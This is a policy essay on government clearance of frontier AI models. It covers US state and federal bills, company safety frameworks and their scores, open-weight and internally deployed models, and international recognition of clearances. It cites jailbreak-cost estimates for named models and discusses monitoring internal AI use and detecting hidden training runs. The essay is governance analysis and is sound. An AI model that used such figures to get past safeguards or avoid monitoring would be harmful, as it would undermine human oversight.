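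In California, a developer can publish its report on the day of release, and nobody in the state government has to read it first. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, so the fine alone would hardly deter a launch. The law also protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026), which may matter more because staff often know about a problem before outsiders do.

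SB 53 contains an indirect release rule, because a large developer has to follow its own published framework. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one without them would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with reasons within 30 days. The law enforces only the promises companies choose to make, which gives them a reason to promise less. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also reduced what California could hold it to.

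New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes, brought the law close to California's SB 53. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

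Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The audit doesn't clear individual models, so an auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures well and still have no say in the launch of a model that those procedures had let through.

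Two California bills from 2025 would have set rules for AI certification and audits without requiring clearance before release. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits.

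None of the three state safety laws requires developers to document their training data or show that a model's answers are traceable. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013.

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which advises California on carrying out SB 53. The paper defends the law's approach, in which the state trusts companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and checks what they claim. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends that California develop its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

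This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, provided that the evidence is eventually acted on. The incidents of 2026 have already produced a good deal of evidence. Some of the advice comes from people close to the subject. One co-author has since moved to the California office that receives companies' incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and a third works at Transluce.

### Who could block a model under the federal proposals

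Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Both proposals would use independent verification organisations. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current budget, and put it in charge of those organisations, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

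| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | If nobody acts before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June order, now in force | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order itself | The developer can release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The developer can release |
| Great American AI Act draft | Private organisations under CAISI | Nobody has to decide before release | The developer can release |
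| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The developer can release |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or licensed private organisations | Whichever body does the vetting | Sexton gives no deadline |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. If the finding came three days before a planned launch and the organisation took the full 72 hours, the Secretary would learn of it on launch day. An order a day later would still prevent most of the harm from a hosted model, but it would come too late for open weights. Open-weight models should therefore have a much shorter reporting deadline, or their developers should have to wait for the Secretary's decision before release.

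Sexton's main criticism is that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether the government should block it. He would make that decision compulsory and keep models that failed off the market. CAISI could do the vetting, which would be simple and make it easier to use classified information. But agencies can be slow, and a White House that controlled release could abuse the power. Private organisations might be faster and less exposed to politics, but the companies they audited would pay them, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

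He also wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. That would prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over Fable 5, but it wouldn't settle whether a model launches or stays in testing when the reviewer is late. Congress would have to decide that, and fund CAISI properly either way.

Third Way supports its case by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear power, which it says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison with cars is misleading because American car makers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars and orders recalls afterwards. This system is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to licensing. It works partly because the safety standards for cars are detailed and public, and no such standards exist yet for AI models.

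Companies and some legislators disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write the requirements of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, bar states from making their own, and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Great American AI Act would leave existing state safety laws in place. If Congress overrode those laws and required nothing beyond disclosure, Illinois would lose the country's only compulsory audit.

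### The case against mandatory clearance

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has been among the most consistent opponents of licensing. When the White House kept its framework secret in August, he called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including over 130 in New York. He argued that because companies sell nationally, they would end up following the strictest state's rules, which would slow the United States in its race with other countries.

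His argument about states is strong, but it supports a single federal rule just as well as having none. The argument about secrecy applies even more directly to what the government does now. Under a published licensing law, a developer would at least know what it had to prove.

Opponents also have a simpler objection, which Trump made in the June order when he promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration hopes cooperation will quickly get the best models to the people who defend hospitals, banks and power networks. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July and had early access to a Google cyber model the same month. So cooperation has worked with companies that wanted it, but when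 a company refuses, the government has only the kind of power it used against Anthropic.

The argument about political power is the hardest to answer. An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish a company for its politics, which is easy to imagine after the Fable 5 suspension. Supporters reply that the government already has the power and that a law would limit it. Anthropic, which complied with the order while objecting to it, takes this view and still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, but they wouldn't prevent an administration from appointing a loyal head of CAISI or treating one company's paperwork more strictly than another's. Anthropic's draft bill protects against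 such abuse better than the FRONTIER Act, because a judge would have to agree before the government could suspend a model.

Critics also doubt that a reviewer could keep up with new models. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that they arrive every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, long after Europe and Asia did. A reviewer of AI models would have to work on a fixed timetable of weeks and accept less certainty.

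In its objection to the June order, Anthropic accepts, as OpenAI does, that some jailbreaks will probably get through any developer's safeguards. A law that refused clearance to every model with a known weakness would therefore refuse all of them, and opponents are right that this would amount to a ban. A workable law would have to state how serious a weakness must be before it blocks a release, which the government has never done in public.

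## Applying the same requirements to every developer

If two chatbots have both been cleared, a hospital choosing between them will assume they met the same standard. Today developers write their own safety standards, and some have none.

### What companies promise now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve that had been published by then. Researchers at SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't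 mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them all.

The scores are based on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company can also earn points for a promise and then break it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised.

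In the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral judge of the industry.

| Company | Score for its framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
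| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere | 11%, 10%, 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework | F |

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect the missing answers.

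A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore promise much more just by adopting provisions that their competitors already have. The gap is widest in governance. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit of AI risks. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but the reviewers would check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

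Several companies also reserved the right to loosen their rules if a competitor did. Google DeepMind may weigh how much its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

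An auditor who held each company to its own framework would apply different rules to similar models. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that one model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They propose a common minimum that every company measures in the same way, leaving each free to be stricter.

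Outsiders can already run the same test on several companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area. A rule requiring an estimated jailbreak cost of at least $10,000 before release would have blocked Gemini and Grok, whatever their developers' own policies allowed.

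### Developers too small for the thresholds

Laws on the most capable models usually exempt developers below some level of computing power or revenue. Belfield gives a good reason for using computing power. A government often can't tell what a model can do until the developer has trained it, but the developer knows beforehand roughly how much computing the training will take. The exemption works badly for specialised models. A start-up that trained a model on virus data might produce something dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computing behind GPT-6 Astra.

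The authority could instead exempt models based on a short, free screening test. It would test any model that a developer wants to offer to the public and require a full safety case only for those that score above a warning level. For wrong medical answers or false citations, the number of users is a better guide to which models need a full safety case, because a fault that reaches 2,000 people does less harm than one that reaches 200 million.

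Cloud hosts could enforce the requirements by asking for a model's screening result before selling access to it. App stores could ask for the clearance number of the model behind each new chatbot, much as Chinese products have to display a filing number. A developer that runs its own servers and offers its chatbot on a website would avoid both checks, so the authority would also need the power to act against it directly.

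### Open-weight models from abroad

A foreign company that ignores a country's rules and publishes its model's weights for free may have no office, staff or sales there. The authority could then treat any business that offers the model to the public in that country, such as a download site or a cloud company that rents it out, as an importer and require it to submit the evidence.

Anyone can download an open model's weights, test its abilities and try to restore those the developer removed, but an importer can't produce training records that the developer keeps secret. Waiving the records for foreign models would reward secrecy and give domestic developers a reason to publish through a foreign subsidiary. Insisting on them would deprive small businesses of many cheap models. A government that wants one standard has to accept that loss or relax the records requirement for everyone.

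Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Future of Life Institute's index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models openly. It has a point about methods, because a developer can't monitor or ban the users of a model they run themselves. But that is a reason to ask for different evidence, not to accept more harm. Anterola and colleagues show how one limit could cover both kinds of release. They estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

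number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then multiply the rest by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public interface, lower for vetted users and potentially higher for open weights.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a yearly harm of $100 million. If a new model raised the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm would be $180 million, so the model would add $80 million. Under a limit of $100 million in added harm, the developer could offer the model through a public interface. If open weights doubled the added harm to $160 million, the developer couldn't publish them. The method's weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for hacking as illustrative, and they found too little evidence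 to set any number for biological weapons.

Controls on hosts and importers would protect ordinary users much better than they would stop a determined attacker, who can download the weights from a foreign site. Belfield proposes acting earlier in the supply chain by letting only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI import the most advanced chips. He notes that between one and three companies control many steps in making these chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The import rule would affect future models but leave existing weights in circulation. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers learned to train leading models with less computing power or across scattered sites.

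### Companies that modify someone else's model

Brundage and colleagues treat a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, through further training or new features such as tools, even if someone else built the model. Their proposed audits exclude companies that only deploy a model. The hard part is deciding what counts as significant, because a law firm that trains an open-weight model on contracts and a security company that trains it on records of successful hacks have both done further training.

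The original developer could publish a fixed set of tests with its results, and the modifier would rerun them. If the scores for dangerous abilities and refusals hadn't changed by more than the margin of error, the original clearance would carry over. Otherwise the modifier would have to apply as a developer. Either way, the modifier would need records only for the data it added, and would have to pass the live citation test if it had connected the model to a search engine.

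When companies modify a model through the developer's interface, the developer can run the tests before switching on the new version. For downloaded weights, the pressure to get clearance would have to come from large customers and insurers. A hospital could refuse to buy a product without a current clearance, and an insurer could exclude claims caused by an uncleared model. Insurers can price frequent, moderate losses, such as those from wrong advice, more easily than a catastrophe that could exceed any policy. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result has neither customers nor insurance. The authority should therefore judge open weights as though someone had already removed the refusals.

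### Models that never leave the company

Cloud hosts, app stores and customers have no control over a model that a company builds for its own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. This matters because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, staff often use versions that do not refuse requests, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

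When Kwon and Casper compared the rules in January 2026, laws in California and New York both covered internal use, but neither defined "extensively", a word that helps determine when the duties apply. A federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, allowed enforcement only after external release. The EU's rules seem to cover a company's own use, but the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

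Internal models also change continuously, so there may be no finished version to clear. The authority could clear the conditions of use instead. A company would have to show that its monitoring and access limits work before letting a model change important code or start training runs, and again before removing a limit. This would also meet the Future of Life Institute's recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving a model to many staff.

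Belfield suggests looking for hidden models by giving auditors of large data centres anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the challenge wouldn't reveal what the chip was computing. These checks might reveal secret training, but not what employees do with a finished model. To monitor that, the authority would need embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers.

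### Why neither company waits alone

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, have similar models ready, and both models would benefit from another month of testing. Each number is the value of an outcome to one company, counting its profits and the damage that an accident would do to the whole industry.

| | Beta waits | Beta launches |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha waits | 10 each | Alpha 2, Beta 8 |
| Alpha launches | Alpha 8, Beta 2 | 6 each |

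If Beta waits, Alpha does best by waiting too, because a payoff of 10 is better than 8. If Beta launches, Alpha does best by launching, because 6 is better than 2. Beta faces the same choice. Both would prefer to wait together, but Alpha will wait only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that Beta will. A rumour that Beta is about to launch could be enough to make both launch.

In this situation a believable promise may be enough. If each company had an outside auditor who could confirm to the other that testing was continuing, neither would have a reason to launch first. But if launching alone were worth 12, Alpha would launch even if it were certain that Beta would wait, and a promise would not work without a penalty. A penalty of more than 4 would make waiting the better choice whatever Beta did. The penalty would have to grow with the value of launching first, which the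 capped fines in American state laws do not do.

Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind similarly writes that its framework will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues report. Clauses that let a company relax its safety standards when its competitors relax theirs make sense for each company but harm them all, because each relaxation lowers the standard by which the others judge themselves. Stelling and colleagues report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company if its competitors went ahead anyway. Like Anthropic's defence of dropping its pledge to pause, this is an argument for binding every developer.

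Mandatory clearance would prevent companies from launching alone, but only those it covers. A foreign company as advanced as Alpha and Beta could still launch while they waited for clearance, and Alpha and Beta would then press the government to drop the rule.

A shared standard can also protect large companies from new competitors. If a full audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of it on the audit, while one with $5 million would spend 40%. Large developers could also book the few qualified auditors months ahead and help write the tests. A minimum that copies the best defences already in use, as FAR.AI proposes, would require a newcomer to match defences that had taken its competitors years to build.

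Sexton wants vetting to be "pro-competitive", meaning that it shouldn't be so burdensome that it deters responsible competitors. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, giving every applicant the same deadline and offering free screening would all help. The authority could also let small developers use approved filters made by others. It should be more reluctant to lower the safety threshold for small companies, because a weapon designed with a start-up's model is just as dangerous.

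### Whether one country could accept another's clearance

A developer could reasonably object to repeating every test in 30 countries, and most of those countries lack the staff to run the tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI or for reporting incidents. Many governments would therefore have to rely on other countries' work.

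Before relying on a foreign clearance, a regulator would need to know what it covered. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 21 provisions that centre on safety testing, but in most cases the rules it surveys don't specify a threshold, a benchmark or what counts as failure. Only two provisions, in the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's 2024 approach to evaluations, ask how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Chinese and Western requirements differ even more. A Chinese filing is no evidence that a model won't help with a biological weapon, and a model that had passed every American test could still fail in China because of its answers about the Communist Party.

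Countries could share evidence and still make their own decisions about release. The EU and the United States do this for medicines. Each relies on the other's inspections of drug factories but decides separately which drugs to approve. Similarly, a British result on an AI model's hacking ability could be valid in France if it identified the exact model and the safeguards that were on. Evidence on citations and refusals would be less useful abroad, because a model may behave differently in another language. Each country would still decide for itself on copyright and political content. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests building safety cases from reusable parts that a developer can select for each country, but warns that countries expect different standards of evidence.

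Accepting another country's decision outright is quicker but riskier. Aviation authorities worldwide relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so they repeated its mistake. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Any agreement to accept foreign AI clearances would need to let a country see the tests behind a clearance, repeat some of them, and hear at once when the original authority suspends a model.
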